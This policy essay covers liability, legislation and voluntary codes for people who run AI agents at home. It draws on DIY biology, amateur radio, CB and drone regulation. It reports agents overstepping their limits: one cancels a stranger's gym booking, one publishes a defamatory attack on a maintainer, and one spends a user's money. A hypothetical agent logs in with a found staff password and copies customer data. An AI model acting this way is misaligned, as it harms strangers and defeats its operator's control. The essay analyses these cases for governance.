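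Published advice would help a court decide what counts as careful use. A claimant would cite advice such as the Australian Signals Directorate's after the gym incident. The operator would reply that OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default and that ordinary people don't change defaults. This argument has some merit and may persuade a court while agents are new, but it should persuade fewer courts as reports of incidents accumulate.

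A bigger obstacle to a negligence claim is that many courts refuse to compensate purely financial loss when there is no injury, property damage or special relationship between the parties. If an agent gets a stranger's booking cancelled or wastes a volunteer's week, that person may therefore be unable to recover the loss in negligence.

Defamation law protects reputation, which the MJ Rathbun agent attacked. In the United States the claimant must show a false statement of fact. Accusing a maintainer of insecurity is probably opinion, but the details the agent invented could qualify. A private individual must also show that the publisher was at least negligent, and an operator who gives an agent a combative personality and a blog and then doesn't read the posts looks fairly negligent. A public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it.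 Courts wrote these rules for newspapers with editors. An operator who never read the post had no doubts about it, so inattention perversely works as a defence against a public figure's claim.

The operator faces more legal risk once they learn that their agent has posted something defamatory. Under a traditional rule, someone who knows that defamatory material is displayed on property they control, and unreasonably fails to remove it, can be liable for its continued publication, but courts have been slow to extend this rule to websites. The federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's posts would probably not protect the operator, because it covers information provided by another person or entity, and the agent is a tool rather than a person or entity.

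Contract law gives the person running an agent the least leeway. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an automated program can form a binding contract even if no individual reviewed what it did. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The hotel did nothing wrong, and the user will usually have to pay or rely on the cancellation policy. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) describes a similar case, in which OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission. That user could complain to OpenAI, but a person running a local model has no supplier to ask for a refund.

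California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. In civil cases, it bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has no exception for individuals, so it applies to hobbyists as well as companies, and the word "modified" covers someone who has removed a model's refusals.

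AB 316 creates no new liability, and the claimant must still prove every element of negligence or defamation. The statute bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but they keep their other defences, including that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. A jury may find it hard to tell the barred argument from the claim that nobody could have expected an agent to act that way. The statute also does not establish the intent that a hacking charge requires.

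### The European exemption for personal use, and China's labelling duty

The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI systems. Article 2(10) exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. Someone whose agent sorts the family's email therefore has no deployer duties under the Act. Someone whose agent trades or takes on freelance work for them is probably not exempt, because the activity is not purely personal.

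The exemption covers only the duties of deployers. Someone who assembles an agent and puts it into service for their own use could arguably also count as a "provider", the Act's term for those who develop AI systems. But most provider duties concern high-risk uses such as recruitment or credit scoring.

Other EU law still applies, and data protection law is probably the most useful part of it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has its own exemption for household activity, but the EU's Court of Justice held in Lindqvist (2003) that publishing personal details on an openly accessible website is not household activity. An operator in Europe whose agent researched a stranger and posted an attack would therefore probably be responsible for that data. The victim could demand its removal, complain to a regulator or claim compensation. In a compensation claim for a breach of the GDPR,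 the court presumes the operator was at fault, and the operator has to disprove it. That is a considerable advantage over US negligence law for a victim who cannot inspect the operator's computer.

For other harms, victims depend on each country's rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it is aimed at manufacturers and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption may well cover a harness that volunteers maintain.

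China addresses individual users more directly, mainly through rules about content. Its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require people who post AI-generated material online to declare it and to use the platform's labelling function. They also forbid anyone from maliciously removing or disguising these labels. If an agent posts as though it were human, its operator would breach the measures, wherever the model runs. China's 2023 rules on generative AI govern services offered to the public, so they largely do not apply to a model that someone runs privately at home. The Cybersecurity Law forbids both individuals and companies from intruding into other people's networks.

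The Chinese duty is modest and applies to posting, which a platform can see. The European exemption depends on why someone uses an agent, and outsiders usually do not know the reason.

### Two bills in the US Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded to the July break-in with the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, "announced" the bill, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described it as already introduced.

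For people who run agents at home, the most important part of the bill is how it treats the operator's state of mind, and news accounts differ slightly on this. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that users would be liable for "reckless deployment". According to 葉 (2026), in the Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. The second version is harder to prove because it seems to require knowledge as well as recklessness. In US criminal law, a reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway. Under the Roll Call version, a prosecutor could therefore convict an operator who knew the agent might well break into a system and left it running, without proving that anyone chose the particular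 target.

Developers would face a lower threshold for liability. As 葉 describes the bill, they would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking. The phrase "should have known" comes from negligence law. For an agent run at home, it is unclear who the developer would be. It could be the company that trained the model, the volunteers who maintain the harness or whoever published the copy altered to remove refusals. An operator who personally alters the model might be treated as a developer too, and so lose the higher threshold.

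Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, is instead meant to give consumers trustworthy agents that large platforms cannot lock out. Warner, a Democrat, released a draft on 29 June, according to Goodman's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), and introduced the bill on 21 July. A one-page summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes "custodial" agents that owe their user a duty of loyalty, protect the user's data and in return can openly access a range of online platforms. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes a federal registry of trusted agents. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, certify independent bodies to vet the companies that supply agents, according to CyberScoop. Those companies would have to link each agent to its human operator's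 identity and let users grant or withdraw permission.

A self-hosted agent fits this scheme badly. The scheme is designed for a provider that serves a separate user, but at home one person is both, so a duty of loyalty to the user is meaningless. A vetting process designed for vendors would also probably cost a hobbyist more than the agent is worth. OpenClaw's maintainers could perhaps apply on behalf of all users, but they cannot link each copy to its operator's identity because people install and alter copies without contacting them.

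Unless Congress adds a route for people who act as their own provider, a home-run agent would therefore probably not get the guaranteed access. This would not ban home-run agents, but it could still hurt their operators, including careful people who chose a local model for privacy, because a platform that must admit registered agents has a ready reason to refuse all others.

Neither bill has become law. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

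### An agent left alone for a weekend

Suppose a Californian runs an agent on a home computer, using an open-weight model. On Friday evening the operator asks it to find a place in a fully booked class, then goes away. On Saturday the agent finds a staff password in an exposed file, logs in to the booking company's system, cancels a stranger's place and copies part of the customer list. The operator reads the log on Monday.

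| Who acts against the operator | What they must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecutor, under the CFAA | Intentional access, and awareness of the facts that made it unauthorised | The operator was away and had asked only for a booking |
| Booking company, under the CFAA | The same intent, and at least $5,000 of loss within a year | Intent again; the cost of investigating could reach $5,000 quickly |
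| Booking company, for breach of contract | That the operator had accepted terms which the agent broke, and that this caused loss | The operator may never have accepted any terms |
| Booking company or displaced customer, for negligence | Lack of reasonable care that caused foreseeable harm | Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss |

This example is clearer than the real gym case because it involves a staff password. In the gym case, the software let any user cancel any booking. When a system performs no check, a defendant can argue that the access was not unauthorised.

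California's computer-access statute also covers a person who causes access, which fits an agent's operator fairly well. McCarthy notes that the statute is broader than the federal act, but it still requires the person to act knowingly, so the same problem arises in the Saturday example.

Once the operator reads the log on Monday morning, they know the facts that make any further access unauthorised. If they leave the agent running, a prosecutor has a much easier case about everything that follows. Keeping the copied customer list would be equally hard to excuse. If they shut the agent down and tell the company, they have probably committed no crime, though they may still owe money. Current criminal law therefore gives people little reason to monitor their agents but a strong reason to stop them after seeing such a log, so a nervous operator has a slight reason not to look.

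Claims against anyone other than the operator are weaker. The company that trained the model would argue that the operator's settings caused the harm. The volunteers who wrote the harness will have published it with a disclaimer of liability. The disclaimer doesn't bind the displaced customer, who never accepted the licence, but the customer would still have to prove that careless design caused the loss. The strongest of these claims may be against the booking company, for leaving a staff password where a program could find it.

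If the same agent ran in Germany or France, a prosecutor would face the same problem of intent. A customer whose details the agent copied could try to bring a claim under the GDPR, but the operator would argue that the household exemption applies. It is uncertain how a court would treat personal data that an agent took while doing a private task.

### Whether liability is enough

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely mainly on lawsuits rather than new rules, and that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, shares some of the administration's optimism. He told a Senate hearing that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call.

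The case for relying on liability is stronger for private operators than for companies. Liability places no burden on the great majority whose agents never harm anyone. It needs no register, test or inspector, and it covers an open-weight model as easily as a hosted one because it attaches to the person. A court can also distinguish an agent that only reads the news from one that has a bank login and acts without approval, which would be hard to do in a general rule for all operators.

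But many of the harms are too small or scattered to be worth a lawsuit. Someone who loses a place on a gym waiting list is unlikely to hire a lawyer, and if an agent slightly annoys a thousand people, probably none of them will sue. A judgment is also worth only what the operator can pay, and a private individual may have few assets and no insurance that covers an agent's conduct. Many victims, like Shambaugh, would not know whom to sue.

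The threat of a lawsuit is also a doubtful deterrent for people who do not expect to cause harm, and the operators in the documented cases do not seem to have considered the risk. Hobbyists lack the insurers and legal departments that turn court decisions into instructions for companies, so they would have to hear about a decision some other way.

Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, under which they would pay for harm without proof of fault. A bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developer liability suits hosted agents, whose makers can monitor them and spread the cost across their customers. It suits open-weight models much less well, because their developers have no such control and might respond by no longer releasing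 weights. Strict liability for operators would make more sense, because they can switch the agent off, but it would also fall on people who had taken every sensible precaution.

Clearer rules on recklessness, like those the Hawley–Murphy bill proposes, would fix the worst gap in the criminal law and put little burden on careful people. But most of the harm documented so far would still be too small to take to court.

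## Voluntary codes: what community biology shows

For harms too small to take to court, operators could hold one another to a voluntary code of conduct, written by their own community and without legal force. The closest precedent is do-it-yourself (DIY) biology. Its members, from beginners to people with doctorates, run experiments at home or in shared "community labs", outside universities and companies. Germany allows genetic engineering only in licensed laboratories, but the United States has largely left these amateurs to govern themselves, according to Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman's *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (2023).

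The movement's early hub was DIYbio.org, a website and message board. Its founders wanted to establish good practice before many people took up the hobby. The site's *Safety* page lists amateur radio and rocketry among the hobbies they hoped to emulate.

### Two short codes from 2011

In 2011 DIYbio.org held two congresses to draft a code of ethics. Delegates from five European countries met in London in May, and delegates from six North American groups met in San Francisco in July. Each congress wrote its own draft, and DIYbio.org keeps both on a page called *DIYbio Code of Ethics*.

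Both drafts commit members to transparency, safety, open access, education and peaceful purposes. The North American draft has seven headings and adds respect for the environment and a defence of tinkering as a route to insight. The European draft has ten and covers more of what members owe to outsiders. It adds modesty ("Know you don't know everything"), respect for living systems, responsibility towards them, honest answers to people's concerns, and accountability for one's actions. Both drafts have the same safety rule, "Adopt safe practices", which is too vague to determine whether a particular experiment has broken the code. Neither includes a complaints procedure or a penalty.

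Neither draft has been formally revised since. DIYbio.org gives no reason and invites groups to adapt the texts for themselves. The most likely explanation is that principles this general rarely go out of date, while labs that needed more specific rules wrote their own. The organisation also became less active, and Mehlman and colleagues write that it essentially ceased operations in 2018. A year later an annual gathering, the Global Community Bio Summit, adopted a new ethics document. Its 12 principles are written as questions, such as "How will we hold each other accountable?", so they are no easier to enforce than the earlier drafts.

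### How a lab makes its rules stick

Community labs turned these principles into conditions of entry. At SoundBio Lab in Seattle, someone who wants to run a private project signs a code of conduct and a liability waiver, submits the project for review, passes safety training and shows staff that they can use the equipment. Staff must approve any biological material before it enters the lab. Under the lab's *SoundBio Membership Details & Code of Conduct* (2023), ordinary violations count towards three strikes and serious ones end membership at once. The board can also expel a member immediately by a two-thirds vote.

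Expulsion is a real penalty because members lose access to things they want. For $55 a month, a SoundBio researcher gets a key, bench space, shared equipment and access to suppliers' commercial prices. In *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (2013), Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet report that a professional DNA-copying machine alone cost more than $2,000 that year. They also argue that people at the neighbouring benches would be the first to notice unsafe or suspicious work.

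Supervision by neighbours has gaps, though. SoundBio's researchers can come in at any hour, so they may be alone, although the lab has security cameras. BUGSS, a community lab in Baltimore, discourages working alone but does not forbid it. Burkett and Wonilowicz (2025) explain in the *BUGSS Safety Manual* that the lab does not want to review every experiment and expects members to make responsible decisions within general rules. It is stricter about materials. Members need the safety officer's written approval to bring in any organism or hazardous chemical that the lab's inventory does not already cover. This is sensible because a volunteer can check a list of materials much faster than a stranger's experimental plan. The lab also tracks materials to keep its insurance, so its insurer has an interest in the rules too.

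Community labs have copied one another's rules. According to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, BUGSS adapted its first manual in 2012 from that of BioCurious in California, where a safety committee can approve, modify or reject experiments. In October 2020 a group of community biologists published a biosafety handbook of about 250 pages. They recommend that every lab recruit outside advisers, write down its procedure for removing members and appoint someone to screen projects. The handbook includes some advice for home labs, but most of it is written for labs with staff and members.

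### Outside experts and the FBI

In January 2013, DIYbio.org launched Ask a Biosafety Expert, a service where anyone, including people working at home, could send in a question. It began with three experts, according to co-founder Bobe's announcement (2013). The volunteers discussed each question and published an answer, which built up a public collection of advice. They often knew little about the questioner's workspace, which made some questions hard to answer. The service ran for several years on grant money, then closed because of the cost of liability insurance, according to Mehlman and colleagues. An advice service for agent operators could easily face the same problem, since an expert who approves someone's settings may worry about being sued if the agent misbehaves.

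The FBI's early dealings with amateur biologists were hostile. Agents raided basement labs in 2004, the year the prosecution of the artist Steve Kurtz began, and again in 2008. The bureau changed its approach in 2009, when it began sending observers to meetings and labs. In 2011 and 2012, agents and prominent amateurs met at multi-day conferences to explain their work to each other. By 2013 most directors of US community labs had a working relationship with the FBI, according to Grushkin and colleagues. These directors knew whom to call about anything suspicious, and the agents they called understood the hobby well enough to recognise a false alarm.

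Some wariness remained. Bobe joked in 2010 that 30% of the people on the DIYbio mailing list were spammers and the other 70% were law enforcement officials. The outreach also depended on labs with addresses and directors. An agency trying the same with agent operators could approach forums and software projects, but would find few people who could vouch for anyone else's conduct.

### Evidence that norms exist, and that they prevent harm

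Grushkin and colleagues ran the main survey of the movement for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, between January and March 2013. It drew 359 responses, which they estimated at 8% to 12% of the community. Of the 305 people who answered a question about where they worked, 46% used a community lab, 35% a hackerspace (a shared workshop for technology projects) and 28% a university, company or government lab, with some using more than one. About 26% did at least some work at home, but only 23 people, or 8%, worked only there.

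The 8% figure is probably too low, because the researchers found respondents through the DIYbio.org message board, the online forums of labs and hackerspaces, and community leaders, and people who work alone are hard to reach that way. The 26% figure is at least as important, because it means that roughly 80 of the 305 respondents did some work where no other member could see it. In the same survey, 73% favoured openness about their work and 43% thought there should be government oversight in future. These answers are good evidence of the community's attitudes, but the published results do not include accidents.

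Later research has the same limits. For a 2021 dissertation, *For Liberty and Accessible Science for All*, Lim interviewed 43 members of nine US community labs and observed seven of the labs. Lim found little or no evidence in earlier literature for the assumption that such people are likely to be malicious or can easily carry out complex projects. For *Make your own laboratory* (2025), Eireiner interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany. Eireiner recruited them mainly through events, labs and referrals, and acknowledges that people who work at home may be under-represented.

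In a 2021 study of biosafety in DIY labs, Lalitha Sundaram argues that discussions about regulation tend to ignore how far the labs already regulate themselves. A summary from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021), lists the questions Sundaram wants policymakers to consider, including whether an unregulated activity must be unsafe and whether oversight necessarily makes practice safer. Those are the right questions, but answering them would require comparing accidents in labs with strict rules, labs with loose rules and homes with none, which none of these studies does.

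The most useful evidence on behaviour comes from Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform where thousands of volunteers gathered in early 2020 to work on COVID-19. Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, analysed about 1,300 pages of its discussions and related material and interviewed 31 people. Within about a month of the first proposal, a ten-member board had published 15 pages of safety guidelines. Most members wanted only to advise. Some thought compulsory review would drive volunteers away, and others doubted they had the authority or worried about liability if a project they had approved hurt someone.

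Wexler and colleagues interviewed 12 project participants, nine of whom knew about the guidelines. Eight of those nine had received a small grant from JOGL, and had to tick a box on the application form agreeing to follow the guidelines. The three who did not know about them had received no grant. Making the guidelines a condition of the grant therefore seems to have spread awareness quite well. But none of the 12 mentioned using them. Some projects involved only software, many never reached a stage where biosafety mattered, and experienced biologists tended to lead the few that did.

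The guidelines may have been more useful for refusing people. In late 2020, RaDVaC, a group that had published instructions for making and taking a COVID-19 vaccine at home, discussed joining the platform. JOGL's leaders did not take the project on, and two interviewees credited the board's written norms. But the board never formally reviewed the project, and participants remembered the decisive meeting differently, so JOGL might have refused even without guidelines. Wexler and colleagues also warn that people whom a community turns away may carry on in greater isolation.

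Mehlman and colleagues consider self-government adequate for now, partly because they know of no reports of dangerous lapses in community labs. That is mildly reassuring, but a lab that depends on its reputation has a reason not to publicise a near miss. There is strong evidence that community biologists have norms, some evidence that norms help an organisation refuse a project, and very little evidence about how many accidents the norms prevent.

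### Loners, rebels and low capability

A sceptic would say that the riskiest people are those who never join a lab. Some of the Canadians Eireiner interviewed replied that people can hardly succeed in DIY biology without guidance from the community. This is plausible for laboratory work, where beginners need someone to show them techniques, but much less so for agents. A person can install a harness by following a web page, and the model can help them fix mistakes.

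Some prominent figures also reject the norms. The Biopunk Manifesto, which Meredith Patterson presented in 2010, dismisses the precautionary principle (the idea that uncertain risks justify preventive action) as paternalistic, according to *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, but the manifesto also calls on biopunks to take responsibility for their research. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, whose company sells gene-editing kits, livestreamed an attempt to alter a muscle gene by self-injection. Defenders of self-government reply that Zayner is an exception and that the stunt endangered only Zayner. Several of Eireiner's Canadian interviewees were keen to distance themselves from such experiments. But their disapproval does little harm to someone who has their own equipment and a business supplying others. The argument that only Zayner was at risk does not apply to agents, because the gym customer and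 Scott Shambaugh were both strangers to the operators whose agents harmed them.

The low number of known accidents may reflect how little most amateurs can do. In the Wilson Center survey, only 13% of respondents had synthesised a gene in the previous two years, and 45% had added a gene to bacteria. Defenders can answer that these limits are partly deliberate, because most community labs allow only work at the lowest biosafety level, with organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Only 12 of 210 respondents had worked at the next level up. Both explanations are probably true, and the available data cannot show how much each contributes. Lack of skill does not offer the same protection with agents, because the model supplies much of the skill. Andrew, the Australian whose agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking, did not need to know how to find a flaw in booking software.

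### What could take the place of the bench

An agent run at home does not need a shared lab bench, and other hobbyists do not see it at work. A voluntary code for operators of such agents would need another place that offers something they want and where others can see what they do.

A harness project such as OpenClaw is one candidate. Its maintainers choose the default settings, write the instructions that beginners follow and run the help channels. They can ban someone from those channels, but anyone can copy the software, so the banned person can keep using it.

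Public repositories could screen skills the way BUGSS checks incoming materials. In early 2026, people who published on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public repository, needed a GitHub account at least a week old, and the site automatically hid a skill after more than three users reported it. Such checks can protect operators from malicious skills, but they do less to protect the public from a careless operator, who can write a skill at home or have the agent write one.

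Experienced forum users can criticise a dangerous set-up, as a colleague in a lab might. But they see only what the operator posts, and an operator who expects criticism can leave out the details that would prompt it.

The most promising substitutes for a community lab are the websites and open-source projects where agents try to act. The people who run them can see an agent's work and refuse it, and some already have rules. English-language Wikipedia has long had a policy for bots, the programs that edit its articles automatically. A bot's operator must apply for approval, normally after a trial, give the bot its own account, identify themselves as its operator and respond to complaints. Every edit goes into a public log, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions. This resembles a community lab quite closely. However, the policy suits programs with one narrow task, and a trial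 would reveal less about an agent that chooses its own tasks.

Software projects have written shorter rules. LLVM, which makes widely used programming tools, lets contributors use AI but requires a human to read and take responsibility for every submission. It also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and reserves some easy tasks for human beginners, much as matplotlib's maintainers did. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, makes contributors responsible for AI-assisted work and asks them to disclose significant use of AI.

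Each of these codes protects only the place that adopted it. Codes that operators have written for their own conduct everywhere are much harder to find, and the safety advice that comes with a harness mostly concerns the operator's own files and passwords. Exclusion is also a weaker sanction than in a lab, where an excluded member loses access to the equipment. An agent that one project refuses can try the next within minutes, as the MJ Rathbun agent did. Its anonymous operator also had no standing in the matplotlib community to lose.

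### A sample code for operators

A useful code would contain only rules that another person could check, unlike "Adopt safe practices." The following eight rules would cover most of the neglect documented in 2026.

| Subject | Rule | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Every account the agent uses with strangers states that an AI agent runs it | Read the profile |
| Contact | The profile gives an address at which the operator answers within two days | Send a message |
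| Host's rules | The agent works only where the site or project allows agents, and stops when someone there refuses its work | Compare the public record with the host's policy |
| Named people | The operator reads and approves anything about an identifiable person before the agent publishes it | Ask for the approval record |
| Other people's property | The agent cannot spend money, or change or delete anything belonging to someone else, without approval | Inspect the permission settings |
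| Instructions | The agent cannot edit its own standing instructions, and the operator keeps dated copies | Inspect the file permissions and copies |
| Time limit | Unattended operation stops after 24 hours unless the operator renews it | Look for unbroken activity in public logs |
| Harm | An operator who learns of harm stops the agent that day and removes or corrects what it did | Compare the time of the complaint with later activity |

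The rule on hosts would probably have prevented the Rathbun attack, because under matplotlib's policy on human involvement the agent would not have submitted its change, and the maintainers would have had nothing to reject. The rule on named people is the next most useful. If Shambaugh is right that the agent probably acted alone, the rule would have required the operator to read the attack before it was published. An operator who supervised so loosely might have approved it unread, but could not then have denied responsibility for approving it. If the operator ordered the attack, the rule would not have stopped it, because the operator would have approved it.

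Other rules would have limited the damage. They would have let Shambaugh write to the operator directly instead of publishing appeals, and the agent would have stopped on the day the operator learned of the anger it had caused, not days later. Locked instructions would have kept the agent from adding to its combative personality, if it did so, and dated copies of the instructions would show who wrote the lines about not backing down. The 24-hour limit would not have prevented the attack, which appeared on the first day. A label would have made no difference because Shambaugh already knew the account belonged to an AI agent. The rule on other people's property is meant for cases like the gym booking.

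All this assumes that operators follow the code. JOGL's experience suggests that ticking a box would make them aware of it but might not change what they do. Insurance might give them a stronger reason to comply. Mehlman and colleagues note that associations for model aircraft, rocketry and home brewing offer their members liability cover, and suggest something similar for amateur biologists who submit their projects to a voluntary review board. An association of agent operators could make its code a condition of cover, so that members who broke the code could lose their cover. But insurers have little claims history on which to base a price, and Ask a Biosafety Expert closed because of the cost of cover.

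Default settings would also reach people who never read a code. OpenClaw's maintainers could ship the harness with locked instructions, a 24-hour timer and required approval for posts about named people. An operator could still turn these off, but only deliberately, and a claimant could use that choice as evidence of negligence.

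## Licensing the operator: what amateur radio shows

A voluntary code binds only the people who accept it, whereas an operator licence requires a person to pass a test or make a declaration before starting an activity, and an authority can later withdraw the permission. Amateur radio is probably the best-known technical hobby that requires a licence. Amateurs use their own transmitters to talk to one another, without pay, across a town or an ocean. The United States has licensed them since 1912.

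### How the US amateur licence works

Anyone in the United States may buy an amateur radio and listen to it. To transmit, they need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages civilian use of the radio spectrum. A beginner gets a licence through the following steps.

1. They study from a public list of every question that can appear in the exam, with the answers. The list for the entry-level Technician licence has about 423 questions, according to the test-preparation firm Open Exam Prep.
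2. They sit an exam of 35 multiple-choice questions on FCC rules, operating practice, basic electronics and safety, and need 26 correct answers to pass. At least three licensed amateurs supervise, either in person or by video.
3. They pay about $15 to the people running the session and $35 to the FCC.
4. The FCC adds them to a public database and gives them a call sign, the station's identifying code. They can then transmit.

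Technicians can use all the amateur bands at very high frequencies, where signals mostly travel local distances, and a few slices of shortwave. The next class, General, requires another 35 exam questions and adds access to most of the shortwave bands, where signals can reach other continents. The highest class, Amateur Extra, requires 50 more questions and adds access to all the remaining amateur frequencies.

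A licence lasts ten years, and the holder can renew it without another test. The FCC can order a licensee to retake the exam and cancel the licence of anyone who fails or doesn't turn up. It must offer the holder a hearing before revoking a licence for misconduct.

Volunteers do almost all the examining. The *W5YI Volunteer Examiner's Manual*, from W5YI-VEC, one of the organisations that coordinate them, explains that the government wrote and gave the exams for 70 years, until budget and staff cuts forced it to stop. In 1982 Congress allowed amateurs to take over. They now also maintain the question lists, and the FCC no longer examines anyone.

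On 10 April 2026, 735,304 individuals held a US amateur licence, according to *FCC License Counts* (2026) from ARRL, the national association for amateur radio. About 49% were Technicians. The total has changed little in recent years. ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Population Grows Slightly in 2018* (2019) put it at 755,430 at the end of 2018, though that count came from a different compiler.

*Amateur Radio Operators by Country 2026* (2026), a table that a hobbyist maintains, lists more than 1.3 million licensed amateurs in Japan. That figure includes people who gave up the hobby long ago, because Japan awards the operator's licence for life. A US licence disappears from the active list if the holder does not renew it. An expiry date is a simple way to keep a register accurate, and it would be especially useful for agents, which people can easily set up and forget.

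### Why amateurs comply

Amateurs share a limited set of frequencies, and two nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. A careless operator therefore annoys people who notice at once, know the rules and have a reason to complain. They can also find the source by taking bearings with a directional antenna from two places, since the bearings cross near the transmitter. Some amateurs hunt hidden transmitters this way for sport.

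The licence is also worth having. An amateur radio works without one, but much of the pleasure of the hobby comes from talking to other amateurs, who expect a valid call sign and can refuse to answer without it. Just over half of US licensees have chosen to go beyond the entry level, which is fairly good evidence that people value what a licence allows.

None of this proves that the exam itself makes people behave well, since those who study for it were probably more careful than average to begin with. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of unlicensed amateurs, and online shops sell handheld radios for under $30 without asking for a licence.

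### The citizens' band collapse

The citizens' band (CB) radio licence required no exam, and millions of people wanted one. The FCC launched the popular version of CB in 1958 to give the public a cheap, short-range radio for business and necessary personal messages. Applicants filled in a form and paid a fee. In early 1975, the FCC cut the fee for a five-year licence from $20 to $4. A newspaper column of the time, preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers, described the process as effectively a registration.

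Demand for CB rose sharply after the oil crisis of 1973–74, when truck drivers began using it to warn one another about speed traps. *C B Radio* (Quello, 1976), a text from an FCC commissioner's papers, reports that the FCC gained 1,530,824 new licensees in 1975 and was receiving about 600,000 applications a month in 1976. At that rate, CB drew more applications every two days than the 31,576 new amateur licences the FCC issued in all of 2018. The FCC's *Request for Authority to Dispose of Records* (1977) put the rate at a million a month.

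The FCC could not examine applications properly at this speed. *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band*, a 1975 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that staff spent an average of about two minutes on each one. Many buyers got tired of waiting and transmitted without a licence, so in 1976 the FCC let new owners start transmitting as soon as they had mailed their applications.

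Breaking the rules became normal on citizens band (CB) radio. In the 1975 fiscal year, CB accounted for 31,000 of the radio interference complaints the FCC received, or 55% of the total. When the FCC inspected trucks fitted with CB, nearly 57% of the operators had no licence. The offence it cited most often was failing to give a call sign, since many people preferred nicknames such as "Silver Fox".

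Enforcement was sparse and poorly targeted. Officials needed up to an hour to locate one violator. The FCC had planned 13 travelling enforcement teams but could afford only four. It issued 1,159 fines in the 1974 fiscal year, roughly one for every thousand licences. It could fine only licence holders. An unlicensed operator who committed the same offence normally got a warning letter, so applying for a licence increased a person's legal risk. Congress extended the fines to unlicensed operators in 1978, when millions of people were already on the air.

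People did not learn much from getting the licence either. According to GAO, a copy of the rules cost $5.35, more than the licence itself. In The Christian Science Monitor's *CB radio*, an FCC enforcement official later said that many violators "were not bad people" and had copied what they heard on the air.

A 1982 act of Congress let the FCC authorise CB stations without individual licences, a provision that OMB.report reproduces, and let volunteers take over the amateur exams. The FCC dropped the CB licence in 1983. It admitted that the licence had little value for its cost, and expected to save over $360,000 a year. The number of licensees had already fallen from about 14 million in 1979 to between 5 and 8 million, though officials denied that this was the reason. The CB rules stayed in force, and manufacturers had to pack a copy with every radio.

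An exam would probably not have saved the CB licence. The radios worked as well without a licence, and other people on the channel did not care whether a user had one, so an exam would mostly have produced more unlicensed users. Violations eventually declined, but The Christian Science Monitor linked this to casual users losing interest. Something similar may already be happening with agents run at home, now that public interest in OpenClaw has fallen.

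### Registered drones

Americans who fly drones for fun face lighter requirements than radio amateurs. They must register if their drone weighs at least 250 grams, which costs $5 for three years. They must take a free online safety test from the Federal Aviation Administration. Anyone who picks a wrong answer can correct it, so the test serves as a short lesson. Drones that need registration must also broadcast their identity and position (Remote ID) unless they fly at an approved site.

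The FAA began requiring owners of model aircraft to register in December 2015, and failing to do so could bring up to three years in prison, according to *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation. A hobbyist, John Taylor, sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court struck the rule down for model aircraft because Congress had told the FAA in 2012 not to make any rule about them. The ruling concerned the FAA's powers and did not create a right to fly unregistered, so Congress could reverse it. Congress did so in a defence act signed that December, according to Roberson (2017) and a later opinion from the same court (D.C. Circuit, 2018). An agency that wanted to license agent operators would likewise need clear authority from Congress, or a hobbyist's lawsuit could overturn its scheme.

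Compliance with Remote ID is poor. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), by ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, reports that 139,166 of 456,169 recreational registrations (30.5%) had Remote ID equipment in April 2025, more than a year after the FAA began enforcing the rule. Some of the other registrations may be for drones that are unused or flown only at approved sites, so the rate of violation is lower than 69.5%, but it still looks high.

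Among commercial registrations, whose pilots must pass a supervised exam, the share was 50%. The exam may have helped, but businesses also tend to own newer drones and have more to lose. Rupprecht Law's *Remote ID Compliance Research* found that 61.83% of the registered aircraft from four manufacturers appeared non-compliant. That is one lawyer's count and does not count hobbyists separately, but its explanation that many operators don't know about the rule is plausible.

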